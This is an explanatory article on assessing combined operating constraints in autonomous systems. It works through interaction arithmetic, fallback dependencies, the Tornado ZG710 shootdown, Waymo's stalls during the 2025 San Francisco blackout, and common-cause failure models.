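# Combined operating constraints in autonomous systems: assessing and testing communications loss, incomplete information and time pressure together

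## Operating constraints, and what makes a combination worse than its parts

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, inspection robots and software agents. Each works under operating constraints, which are conditions that limit the information it has, the actions it can take or the help it can request, such as a lost radio link, an out-of-date map or a decision due within seconds. A system may cope with each constraint alone and still fail when two or three occur together, so anyone assessing its risks or planning its tests has to find out how it handles the combination.

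Real systems often meet several constraints at once. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable by sonar. It has limited communications, no satellite positioning and slow information updates, and its engineers only partly know how the water will behave. They also describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work and the drone may also lose its signal. Checklists tend to cover such constraints one at a time. CNA (2021), a US defence research organisation, drew 565 "risk elements" for autonomous systems from hundreds of documents, wrote each one as a question, and suggests that commanders use them as a checklist before an operation. A commander could answer all 565 questions well without considering what happens if two of the answers change for the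 worse at the same time.

### Terms

The levels of an operating constraint are the settings it can take. For example, a command link may be full, intermittent or lost. A combination is two or more operating constraints present at the same time, each at a stated level. The supervisor is the person who monitors the system, answers its requests or can intervene.

A fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue normally, such as asking the supervisor, waiting, stopping or returning. Under guidance from the University of York, a road vehicle outside its permitted conditions may reach a safe state either by handing control back to a human driver or by entering a "minimum risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside.

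Those permitted conditions make up the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows the driving-automation standard SAE J3016 in defining the domain as the conditions for which engineers have specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarises draft United Nations rules that would require manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. These headings cover the vehicle's surroundings, so an assessor may have to add the state of a communications link and the time available for a decision, which matter as much. A domain that lists the permitted levels for each condition separately also implicitly permits every combination of those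 levels.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest that a system could notify its operator as it nears the edge of its design domain, but warn that it may have difficulty detecting when this happens. They describe validating design domains as an open research question.

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as two aircraft on converging paths. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of showing that a system meets its specification (verification) and suits its use (validation). Testing produces the results for this work, and evaluation means judging them.

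### An example: the delivery aircraft

The example here is an invented uncrewed aircraft that carries parcels, plans its own route and has a remote supervisor. When it cannot continue normally, it can ask the supervisor, hold its position, return to base or land at a prepared site. Four operating constraints apply to it, each with three levels.

| Operating constraint | Best level | Middle level | Worst level |
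|---|---|---|---|
| Command link | Full | Intermittent: messages arrive late or in part | Lost |
| Information on traffic and terrain | Complete | Stale: correct some time ago | Wrong, with no sign that it is wrong |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Tens of seconds | Seconds |
| Navigation | Satellite | Inertial only: the aircraft works out its position from its own motion sensors, and the error grows | Undetected error |

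Four constraints at three levels give 81 combinations, including the one in which all four are at their best. Time to decide runs from when the aircraft notices a problem to the last moment a manoeuvre would still help, whatever the state of the link. It is included because, as Larwood and colleagues argue, short decision times raise the risk of failure where people and autonomous systems work together.

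The unit of analysis is one encounter, in which an obstacle lies across the planned route and the aircraft has to change its plan. The encounter counts as a failure if the aircraft passes closer to the obstacle than the prescribed safe distance.

### Two claims about bad combinations

People who warn about bad combinations may mean that the conditions occur together more often than chance would predict, which is a claim about co-occurrence. They may also mean that the conditions do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest, which is a claim about interaction. Public health researchers draw the same distinction. The theory of syndemics holds that diseases cluster in places with harmful social conditions and, once there, make one another worse. In *Syndemics and health disparities*, Tsai and Venkataramani (2016) call these two parts "disease concentration" and "disease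 interaction".

Whether two constraints often occur together and whether their combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects are different questions that need different evidence. A thunderstorm may knock out a radio mast and also force an aircraft to turn at short notice. This common cause makes a lost link and a short deadline coincide more often, but it does not show that the aircraft handles the pair badly. If flight records showed more failures with two bad conditions than with one, and more again with three, that would not show the combination is worse than its parts either, because simply adding the separate effects would produce the same pattern.

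Total risk has a separate place for each claim. It is a sum over all combinations *c*:

**Total risk = Σ P(*c*) × P(failure in *c*) × harm of a failure in *c***

Co-occurrence changes P(*c*), the probability of the combination, while interaction changes the probability of failure once the combination is present. The harm from a failure can also vary. A failure over a crowded street hurts more people than one over a field, and an aircraft with an undetected navigation error may not be over the field where its navigation system places it.

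### Three yardsticks for "worse than its parts"

Interaction is the difference between the failure probability under combined conditions and the probability predicted, using a stated rule, from the failure probabilities under each condition alone. Any claim of interaction has to include the rule, because different rules give different predictions from the same figures.

In a hypothetical example, the delivery aircraft has complete information and satellite navigation, and only the link (full or lost) and the time to decide (minutes or seconds) vary. The probability of failure is p00 = 0.001 with a full link and minutes to decide, p10 = 0.01 when only the link is lost, p01 = 0.02 when only the time is short, and p11 = 0.12 when the link is lost and the time is short.

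**The worst single condition.** The pair is worse than its parts if p11 exceeds the larger of p10 and p01. Here p11 is 0.12, six times the larger single-condition value of 0.02. Pharmacologists make the same comparison for pairs of drugs and call it "highest single agent". Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, warn that exceeding the highest single agent is very limited evidence of synergy, because the pair is not compared with effects that simply add. A test engineer can still use the comparison to check whether testing under the worst single condition also covers the pair, which it does not in this example.

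**The sum of the separate increases.** Losing the link adds 0.009 to the baseline failure probability of 0.001, and the short deadline adds 0.019. If these increases add, the system should fail under both constraints with probability 0.001 + 0.009 + 0.019 = 0.029. The excess over that prediction is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 0.091. A positive excess means that the two constraints together raise the failure probability by more than the sum of their separate increases.

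The **product rule** assumes that the effects of the two constraints multiply. A lost link makes failure 10 times as likely as the baseline and a short deadline makes it 20 times as likely, so together they should make it 200 times as likely, with probability p10 × p01 / p00 = 0.2. The assumed figure of 0.12 is 60% of that, so by this rule the pair is *less* harmful than its parts would suggest.

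Other values of p11, with the separate figures unchanged, give other verdicts:

| p11 | Against the worst single condition (0.02) | Against the sum (0.029) | Against the product (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| 0.12 | Worse | Worse | Less harmful |
| 0.025 | Worse | Less harmful | Less harmful |
| 0.015 | Less harmful | Less harmful | Less harmful |

The disagreement occurs in real data too. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.0011 with neither smoking nor exposure to asbestos, 0.0095 with smoking alone, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, and 0.0450 with both. The joint risk exceeds the sum prediction by 0.0299 but is only 0.78 times the product prediction. They add that if both factors affect the outcome, an interaction must appear on at least one of these two scales. Stating only that two conditions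 "interact" therefore gives little information. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, make the same point about drugs, where the verdict depends on which model of non-interaction the analyst assumes.

VanderWeele and Knol advise reporting both the sum and the product comparison, and consider it generally a mistake to leave out the sum, because it helps in deciding where to spend limited resources. The same reason applies to the aircraft. Suppose an operator can afford a backup link for only some routes, and the backup always works. On routes where encounters leave minutes to decide, it lowers the probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.001 and prevents 9 failures in every 1,000 encounters that would otherwise have had a lost link. On routes that leave only seconds, it lowers the probability from 0.12 to 0.02 and prevents 100. An operator who went by ratios would put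 the backup on the routes where it prevents fewer failures, because a lost link multiplies failures by 10 when there are minutes to decide and by only 6 when there are seconds.

The product rule is also very sensitive to the baseline, which is usually the hardest of the four figures to measure. If the true p00 were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the product prediction would halve to 0.1 and the pair would count as worse than the product, while the sum prediction would barely change, from 0.029 to 0.028. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a run of 1,000 baseline trials has a better than one-in-three chance of showing no failures, and the rule then requires division by zero. The rule can also predict a probability above 1. For example, separate failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 with a baseline of 0.01 give a prediction of 2.

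Foucquier and Guedj describe another rule, Bliss independence, which treats the two effects as independent chances and subtracts their overlap from their sum. At the failure rates in the example, the overlap is under 0.0002, so the result is almost the same as the sum.

They also recount a paradox that matters for how an assessor defines the conditions. If a tester divides one drug between two tubes and treats it as two drugs, it can appear to be in synergy with itself, because the effect of many drugs rises steeply over part of the dose range. In their simulated curve, a single dose gives 25% of the full effect and a double dose gives 91%, where addition predicts 50%. Delay could mislead an assessor of the aircraft in the same way. An intermittent link delays the supervisor's answer. If the assessor measured time to decide from the arrival of that answer, the same delay would count as both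 a link problem and a loss of time, and a steep rise in failures with delay would look like an interaction between link and deadline. The definition of time to decide given above therefore excludes the effect of the link.

With three conditions, the sum prediction becomes p100 + p010 + p001 − 2 × p000. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends this kind of comparison to any number of factors, provided none is protective.

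A combination can do less harm than the sum of its separate effects, as in the lower rows of the table. If a deadline of seconds already rules out any help from the supervisor, losing the link adds little harm, and p11 might be 0.025. The pair could even be safer than the short deadline alone, because an aircraft with a working link might spend its few seconds waiting for an answer, whereas one without a link acts at once.

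### How co-occurrence and interaction meet in total risk

Suppose the aircraft has a lost link in 2% of encounters and only seconds to decide in 5%. If the two are independent, both are present in 0.1% of encounters. If storms tend to bring them together, both might be present in 1%, with the overall 2% and 5% unchanged. Let every failure do the same harm, so that counting failures is enough. The expected failures per 100,000 encounters are then:

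| | Conditions independent (both in 0.1%) | Conditions cluster (both in 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add (p11 = 0.029) | 213 | 213 |
| Effects exceed the sum (p11 = 0.12) | 222 | 304 |

When the effects only add, clustering doesn't change the number of failures. The extra encounters with both conditions bad replace encounters with only one bad, so the added and avoided failures cancel out. Interaction without clustering adds only 9 failures, because both conditions are rarely bad at once. Interaction and clustering together add 91, and in that case the 1% of encounters with both conditions bad accounts for 120 of the 304 failures.

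When two conditions have fixed overall frequencies and all failures are equally harmful, the interaction between the conditions adds P(both) × (p11 − p10 − p01 + p00) to the failure probability. The effect of clustering on total risk therefore depends on whether p11 is above or below the sum p10 + p01 − p00, whatever the product rule gives. Clustering can even reduce risk. With p11 at 0.015, it lowers the expected failures from about 212 to 199. But if a failure with both conditions bad does more damage than other failures, clustering raises total risk even where the probabilities only add.

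## How communications loss, missing information and short time disable each other's safeguards

An autonomous system often has a remedy for each operating constraint, but a second constraint can take that remedy away. If the delivery aircraft lacks information, it can ask its supervisor, which requires a link and time, or look again with its own sensors, which also takes time. If it loses the link, it can decide alone, but it needs good information to do so. If it is in doubt, it can wait, but only if it has time and a safe place to stop. These dependencies are one physical reason to expect some combinations of constraints to cause more failures than the sum of their separate effects predicts.

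### What each fallback depends on

| Fallback | Problem it deals with | What it depends on | What can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the supervisor | Missing or doubtful information | A working link, time for a question and an answer, a supervisor who is free and can see enough to answer | Lost or intermittent link, seconds to decide, many systems asking at once |
| Look again | Missing or stale information | Working sensors, time, a position from which a second look helps | Seconds to decide, fog or darkness |
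| Decide alone | Lost link, or a supervisor who does not answer | Correct information, and planning rules that suit the situation | Stale or wrong information, a situation outside the rules |
| Wait or hold position | Doubt of any kind | Time, a safe place to wait, stored energy | Seconds to decide, no safe place, low battery |
| Return to base | Lost link, or a fault that persists | Navigation, energy for the trip, a clear route, a base that can receive the system | Navigation error, blocked route, closed base |
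| Land or stop at a prepared site | Low energy, or a fault that persists | Navigation, a site within reach, current information that the site is free | Navigation error, stale information |

An assessor can use the table to find which safeguards remain under a given combination of constraints. Suppose the aircraft's traffic information is stale. If it has minutes to decide, it can ask for an update over a full link, or hold its position and look again if the link is lost. If it has only seconds, it can do neither, even with a full link, and has to choose a manoeuvre using information that may no longer be true.

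The aircraft also has to detect that its information is stale, its link is down or its position is doubtful before it can use a fallback. At the worst levels of information and navigation in the example, the aircraft has no sign of the error, so it uses none of its fallbacks, even if they all work.

Waiting uses energy, even though it looks like the least demanding fallback. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that holiday gridlock in July 2026 held up driverless taxis run by Waymo until their batteries ran out, and the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. An aircraft that hovers while it waits for an answer will usually run out of energy much sooner than a car.

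### When two lost safeguards cost more than the sum

A small calculation shows how these dependencies produce an interaction. Suppose the aircraft has two safeguards in an encounter. It can ask the supervisor, which fails with probability a = 0.1, or decide alone, which fails with probability d = 0.01. Assume that they fail independently and that the encounter ends in failure only if both fail. A lost link disables the first, and stale information disables the second.

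| Conditions | Safeguards left | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Link full, information complete | Both | a × d = 0.001 |
| Link lost only | Deciding alone | d = 0.01 |
| Information stale only | Asking the supervisor | a = 0.1 |
| Link lost and information stale | None | 1 |

Adding the separate increases predicts 0.109 for the pair, so the excess is 0.891. This excess equals (1 − a)(1 − d), so it grows as the safeguards improve. If engineers made both safeguards ten times as reliable, tests under either constraint alone would show a tenth of the failures, but the aircraft would still fail every time it met both constraints together. The product rule predicts exactly 1, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale.

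Constraints often weaken a safeguard without disabling it. If one constraint raises a to a′ and the other raises d to d′, their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by (a′ − a)(d′ − d), which is still positive.

The result changes when both constraints affect the same safeguard. Suppose a short deadline prevents the aircraft from asking but does not affect how well it decides alone. The probability of failure is then 0.01 with a lost link, a short deadline or both, whereas adding their separate effects would give 0.019. The earlier example, in which the probability of failure under both constraints was 0.12, fits this model only if the deadline also harms the aircraft's own decisions. The model gives all four figures in that example if a short deadline raises the probability that deciding alone fails from 0.01 to 0.12 and the probability that asking fails from 0.1 to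 about 0.17.

In practice, safeguards seldom fail independently, since the same fog may mislead both the aircraft and its supervisor. Even so, the calculation suggests that the first thing to look for in the table of fallbacks is two constraints that disable different fallbacks for the same problem.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery, a unit that fires surface-to-air missiles, shot down the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died. This account follows the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

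The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without its own voice and data connections to its battalion headquarters. A human crew decided whether to fire, relying on a computer to classify what their radar tracked. The accident is relevant because the crew faced a poor link, missing information and a short deadline at the same time.

The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system began to track the Tornado, which had just started its descent. The Patriot computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they replied to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, and the descending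 Tornado met them. The crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them, and the Tornado did not reply to the IFF query. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

| Condition | What may have caused it | Chance of recovery it removed |
|---|---|---|
| No reply to the IFF query | A fault in the aircraft's IFF, most likely in its power supply | Automatic identification as friendly |
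| Aircrew unaware of the fault | Some power failures may not show in the cockpit | The procedures for returning with a failed IFF |
| Mode 1 codes, an unencrypted form of IFF, not loaded at the battery | Possibly the battery's lack of voice and data connections | A second way to query the aircraft |
| No direct voice or data link to headquarters | The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the US | A wider picture of the airspace |
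| About one minute to decide | The apparent missile attack | Waiting until the aircraft's flight path changed |

The board reported no connection between the fault in the aircraft and the missing equipment at the battery, so those two conditions seem to have coincided by chance. The missing equipment did, however, leave the crew without the wider picture of the airspace, and the board believed that it might also have contributed to the battery's difficulty in getting the Mode 1 codes. Because these two problems may have shared a cause, an assessor who treated the missing codes and the missing link as independent could have underestimated how often they would occur together.

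The battery could reach its headquarters by radio, but only through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. On the scale used for the delivery aircraft, its link was closer to the middle level than to the worst. But the crew would have had only about a minute to send a question through the relay and get an answer.

Several of the board's judgements suggest that removing one condition might have saved the aircraft. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the computer from classifying the Tornado as a missile, even with the battery poorly connected. With a better picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply. If the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course. But their training had taught them to react quickly,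 engage early and trust the system.

The effect of the missing Mode 1 codes is harder to judge. If the power failure disabled every mode of the Tornado's IFF, loading the codes would have made no difference. The board still concluded that their absence made the accident more likely.

The aircrew had their own safeguard, airspace procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times, and ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start, yet there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The officer who reviewed the board's findings recommended an IFF challenge and reply between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. With either measure, the crew would learn of a failure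 and could follow the existing procedures.

The accident shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how large the interaction is. Measuring the interaction requires four failure probabilities, and the accident bears only on the one for the combination. It gives no information on how often a well-connected battery would fire at an aircraft with a silent IFF, or a poorly connected battery at an aircraft that replied. Even for the combination, it provides a single failure and no count of the times a similar combination ended safely. The board's statements about what would probably have happened are expert judgements, which nobody could check by repeating the night with one condition changed.

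The board also named eight contributory factors, including aircraft routing and misleading instructions on flying without IFF. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, and the accident is a single observation of one combination. Investigators look closely at flights that end badly, so there is much less evidence about flights on which the same conditions did no harm.

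### The San Francisco blackout

A fallback can also fail because too many systems need it at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. PG&E, the utility that runs the substation, restored power to the last affected customers early on 23 December (PG&E, 2025).

The main source for what happened to the driverless taxis is Waymo (2026), a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates their passenger service. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. Waymo designs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a vehicle sends a request to a remote assistant, a person in a support centre, to confirm that it can safely proceed, then waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

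Some traffic lights were out from about noon, and Waymo reports no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests began to rise far above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some vehicles waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and started to park its vehicles or send them back to the depot.

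Over the eleven hours, the vehicles in the area made 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 cases according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve the vehicle. The 1,593 figure counts stops, just under two for each of the 829 vehicles, although the SFCTA describes more than 1,500 robotaxis as having stalled.

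Waymo cautions that not all the stops were related to dark traffic lights. Some may have resulted from congestion, other people's erratic driving or routine events such as a crowded merge. It adds that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the vehicle had needed help. The total is therefore not a count of failures caused by delayed confirmations. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the outage, that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It does not say how many of those crossings required confirmation, which an assessor would need to know to estimate how often the fallback failed.

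### How remote assistance saturates

Asking for confirmation works well for one vehicle. It can also work for a large fleet with few assistants, as long as vehicles ask at different times. But a common cause such as a blackout makes every vehicle in the area ask more often during the same hours.

Suppose a fleet has 800 vehicles and 20 assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The assistants can then answer 20 requests a minute. A waiting vehicle makes no new requests, so if demand exceeds that limit, the queue grows until the vehicles still moving make only 20 requests a minute in total. The table gives the averages once the queue has settled, ignoring random bunching of requests.

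| Driving time between one vehicle's requests | Vehicles moving | Vehicles stopped | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 793 | 7 | 1 minute |
| 39 minutes | 780 | 20 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 500 | 25 minutes |

The assistants keep up when vehicles request help no more than once per 39 minutes of driving. If vehicles ask 30% more often than that, the average stop becomes ten times as long and a quarter of the fleet comes to a halt. Testing a single vehicle on a darkened track would not reveal this, because its requests would always get an answer within a minute. This fallback therefore depends partly on whether the assistants have enough capacity for the requests the whole fleet may make at once.

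The available figures on Waymo's remote staffing are incomplete. The Voice of San Francisco reports that questioning at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 revealed that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts Waymo's total fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles. That would mean at least 36 vehicles for each assistant if all 70 worked at once and the whole fleet was on the road. According to the SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles in operation.

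How a company handles its queue of requests can make the delays worse. Soon after the outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order of answers then matters, because a vehicle at the back cannot use its answer until the one in front has moved. Congestion also causes further stops, some of which may need an assistant.

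The blackout also made it harder for vehicles to use the fallback of returning to base. Waymo had begun to call vehicles back at about 3 PM because its own facilities had lost power. Vehicles that later tried to reach a depot had to cross streets already congested, partly by other Waymo vehicles.

### Whether the mobile network failed too

A remote assistant cannot help a vehicle without a working link, so the state of the mobile network matters to the explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) states, without naming a source, that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and cites experts who suspected that vehicles had lost contact with their remote staff. The most direct evidence is a Waymo spokesperson's statement, two days after the outage began, that the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros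 and Harrison-Caldwell, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, 2025).

In its later blog post and filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention a loss of connectivity. The network was probably degraded in some places, but none of these accounts gives the severity or the number of vehicles affected. A large share of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on, which suggests that many links still worked, but this is weak evidence because some of those stops may not have needed an assistant.

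The two explanations call for different remedies. Extra assistants would shorten a queue and a second mobile network would reconnect vehicles that had lost their signal, but neither would solve the other problem. If both problems were present, the power cut put out the traffic lights, increased the number of questions and made some of them harder to send. A test with dark traffic lights, a full link and an idle assistant would have reproduced only the first of these effects.

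### The city's account

The city identified 42 separate reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. These figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed for the fire, police and emergency management departments. The agency warns that staff did not keep these records to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that this effect can be hard to separate from that of the power cut.

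Between about 3 PM and 8 PM, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The hotline is a second fallback that the city uses to ask for help with a stuck vehicle, and it too depended on a limited number of people. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's management directly.

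The timing of the calls does not quite fit Waymo's account that the trouble began at about 5 PM. By then dispatchers had been calling the hotline for about two hours, and the first firefighters to reach the substation had found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic when they arrived at 2:20 PM. Reports were most frequent between 6 PM and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new trips but did not by itself clear the streets.

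The most serious delays affected people outside the vehicles. A stopped Waymo vehicle held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Waiting may reduce the risk of a collision when a robotaxi is uncertain at a dark intersection, but it delays anyone behind, including people who urgently need to get through. Smith argues that a vehicle that pauses in an active traffic lane, in a way that a human driver would not, may not have reached a minimal risk condition. An assessor who counted only collisions would record these stops as successes.

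### Fixes and later events

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, called the episode an "operational management failure" in comments to Fortune (2025) and did not think the cars' software had failed. Waymo's remedies cover both operations and software. By January it had introduced an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces how many confirmations they request. At the March hearing it described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems, but would not say when it would have more operational capacity.

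Marking a region lets vehicles decide alone more often, which reduces the load on the assistants but makes the vehicles depend on correct information about where the power is out. If that information comes over the mobile network, it has to arrive before the network degrades. A test of the new arrangement should include a late or wrong blackout map and a weak connection, as well as the dark signals that caused the original problem.

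Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking should address. The city disagreed and asked the CPUC to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to require each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and to test it in exercises with public agencies. Both regulators said soon after the outage that they were looking into it, but neither appears to have published a finding. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways in November 2026 for a different reason. That order followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

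Outsiders still lack much of the data they would need to check the fixes. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the number of stops during the blackout, after first claiming it was confidential. The climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) complains in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that, in its regular reports to the CPUC, the company still redacts how long stoppages last and where its vehicles stop away from the kerb.

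In November 2026, several vehicles were stopped by a different common cause, heavy rain. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes flooded streets and Waymo vehicles blocking intersections. Waymo paused its service that day only after vehicles had become stuck. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the following week it suspended service at 4 AM on Monday because more storms were forecast. Stopping early gives the company time to park vehicles while the streets are clear, but it requires a warning, which a storm usually gives and a substation fire does not. In a sudden blackout, the company therefore still depends on how quickly its staff notice the rise in requests and how many vehicles can still move when they do.

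## What assessing one condition at a time leaves out

Most risk assessments start from a register, which lists each hazard in its own row with a likelihood and a severity. Like a checklist, a register can miss combinations of hazards, such as the dark traffic lights and slow remote assistance during the San Francisco blackout.

Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, describe the usual way to score hazards. The assessor rates likelihood on a scale of four to seven categories, from improbable to frequent, and severity on a similar scale, from negligible to catastrophic. A step on either scale often represents a factor of ten. The two scores are combined in a grid called a risk matrix, and engineers then work on the hazards with an unacceptable pair of scores. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*,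 a thesis on the US Department of Defense's version of this matrix, object that assessors overlook whatever they cannot quantify, which may then stay hidden until an accident. Combinations of conditions are easy to overlook because there is seldom a figure for how often they occur.

A short register for the delivery aircraft might look like this, with each condition present in 1% of encounters to keep the arithmetic simple.

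| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Safeguard credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command link lost | 1% of encounters | High | The aircraft decides alone |
| Traffic information stale | 1% of encounters | High | The aircraft asks its supervisor |
| Satellite navigation lost | 1% of encounters | High | The aircraft returns to base on inertial navigation |

The overall assessment may be wrong even if every row is right. The assessor may treat the conditions as independent, count on a safeguard that another condition removes, assume that the aircraft was working properly when the trouble began, or rely on tests that changed only one condition at a time.

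### Treating the conditions as independent

If the two losses are independent, the aircraft loses both its link and its satellite navigation in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of encounters, or 10 in 100,000. Analysts often assume independence in a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures lead to a large one. Gorman and Payne note that the conditions at the ends of the tree's branches are nominally independent, and that the analyst uses their probabilities to calculate the probability of the large failure.

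Reliability engineers correct for shared causes with the beta-factor model. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, define β as the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. Suppose two similar components each fail with probability Q. The model splits Q into a shared part, βQ, and a separate part, (1 − β)Q. Both components fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each happens to fail separately:

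**P(both) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²**

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part contributes 0.001 and the separate failures contribute 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the failures were independent.

| β | P(both) when Q = 0.01 | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.00030 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.00059 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 11 |
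| 0.2 | 0.00206 | 21 |

The error from assuming independence grows as the components improve. If Q falls to 0.001 and β stays at 0.1, the true probability of a double failure is about 100 times the estimate that assumes independence. A tenfold improvement in each component makes a double failure only about ten times rarer, rather than the hundred times expected if failures were independent.

Analysts estimate β from maintenance and failure records, or from expert judgement where records are lacking. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and, with the help of operating staff, sorted the failures into independent and dependent ones. They suggest values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. They conclude that earlier reliability predictions for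 redundant safety systems may have been too optimistic. Their own values are also uncertain. The figure for fire dampers rests on 44 dangerous failures, 23 of which involved a common cause, and the results differed greatly between installations, some of which had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

Nuclear engineers have longer records and find similar variation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, use a related measure, the share of failure events that disable a given number of components at once. For one set of motor-driven pumps, they estimate that two pumps fail together in about 1.1% of all failure events, but in 3.5% of those with an environmental cause, a category that includes electromagnetic interference. As fractions of failed components, these figures correspond to β values of roughly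 0.02 and 0.07. Ma and colleagues also warn that the parameters are becoming harder to estimate because there are fewer events to learn from. The US database holds 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 and only 13 for 2017 to 2020.

These sources give values of β from about 0.02 to 0.2, which make a double failure 3 to 21 times as likely as it would be if the two failures were independent. None of the values came from drones, so an assessor who borrows from them should calculate the risk using several values.

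Radio jamming can be the common cause of the delivery aircraft losing both its command link and satellite navigation. A jammer transmits a stronger signal that drowns out others, and it can block both systems at once if it covers their frequencies. If jamming causes a tenth of the losses of each, the aircraft loses both in 108 of every 100,000 encounters, compared with 10 if the losses were independent.

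The beta-factor model fits this case only loosely, because a radio link and a satellite receiver are different components and may fail at different rates. Ma and colleagues distinguish the failure of redundant copies from a single digital failure that affects several functions, and recommend that analysts model the second kind of dependency explicitly. For the aircraft, that means giving jamming its own row. If J is the fraction of encounters with jamming, and QL and QN are the fractions in which the link and the navigation are lost for any reason, then:

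**P(both) ≈ J + (QL − J)(QN − J)**

With J = 0.001, QL = 0.02 and QN = 0.005, the result is again about 0.00108. Jamming now accounts for 5% of link losses and 20% of navigation losses, so no single β describes both.

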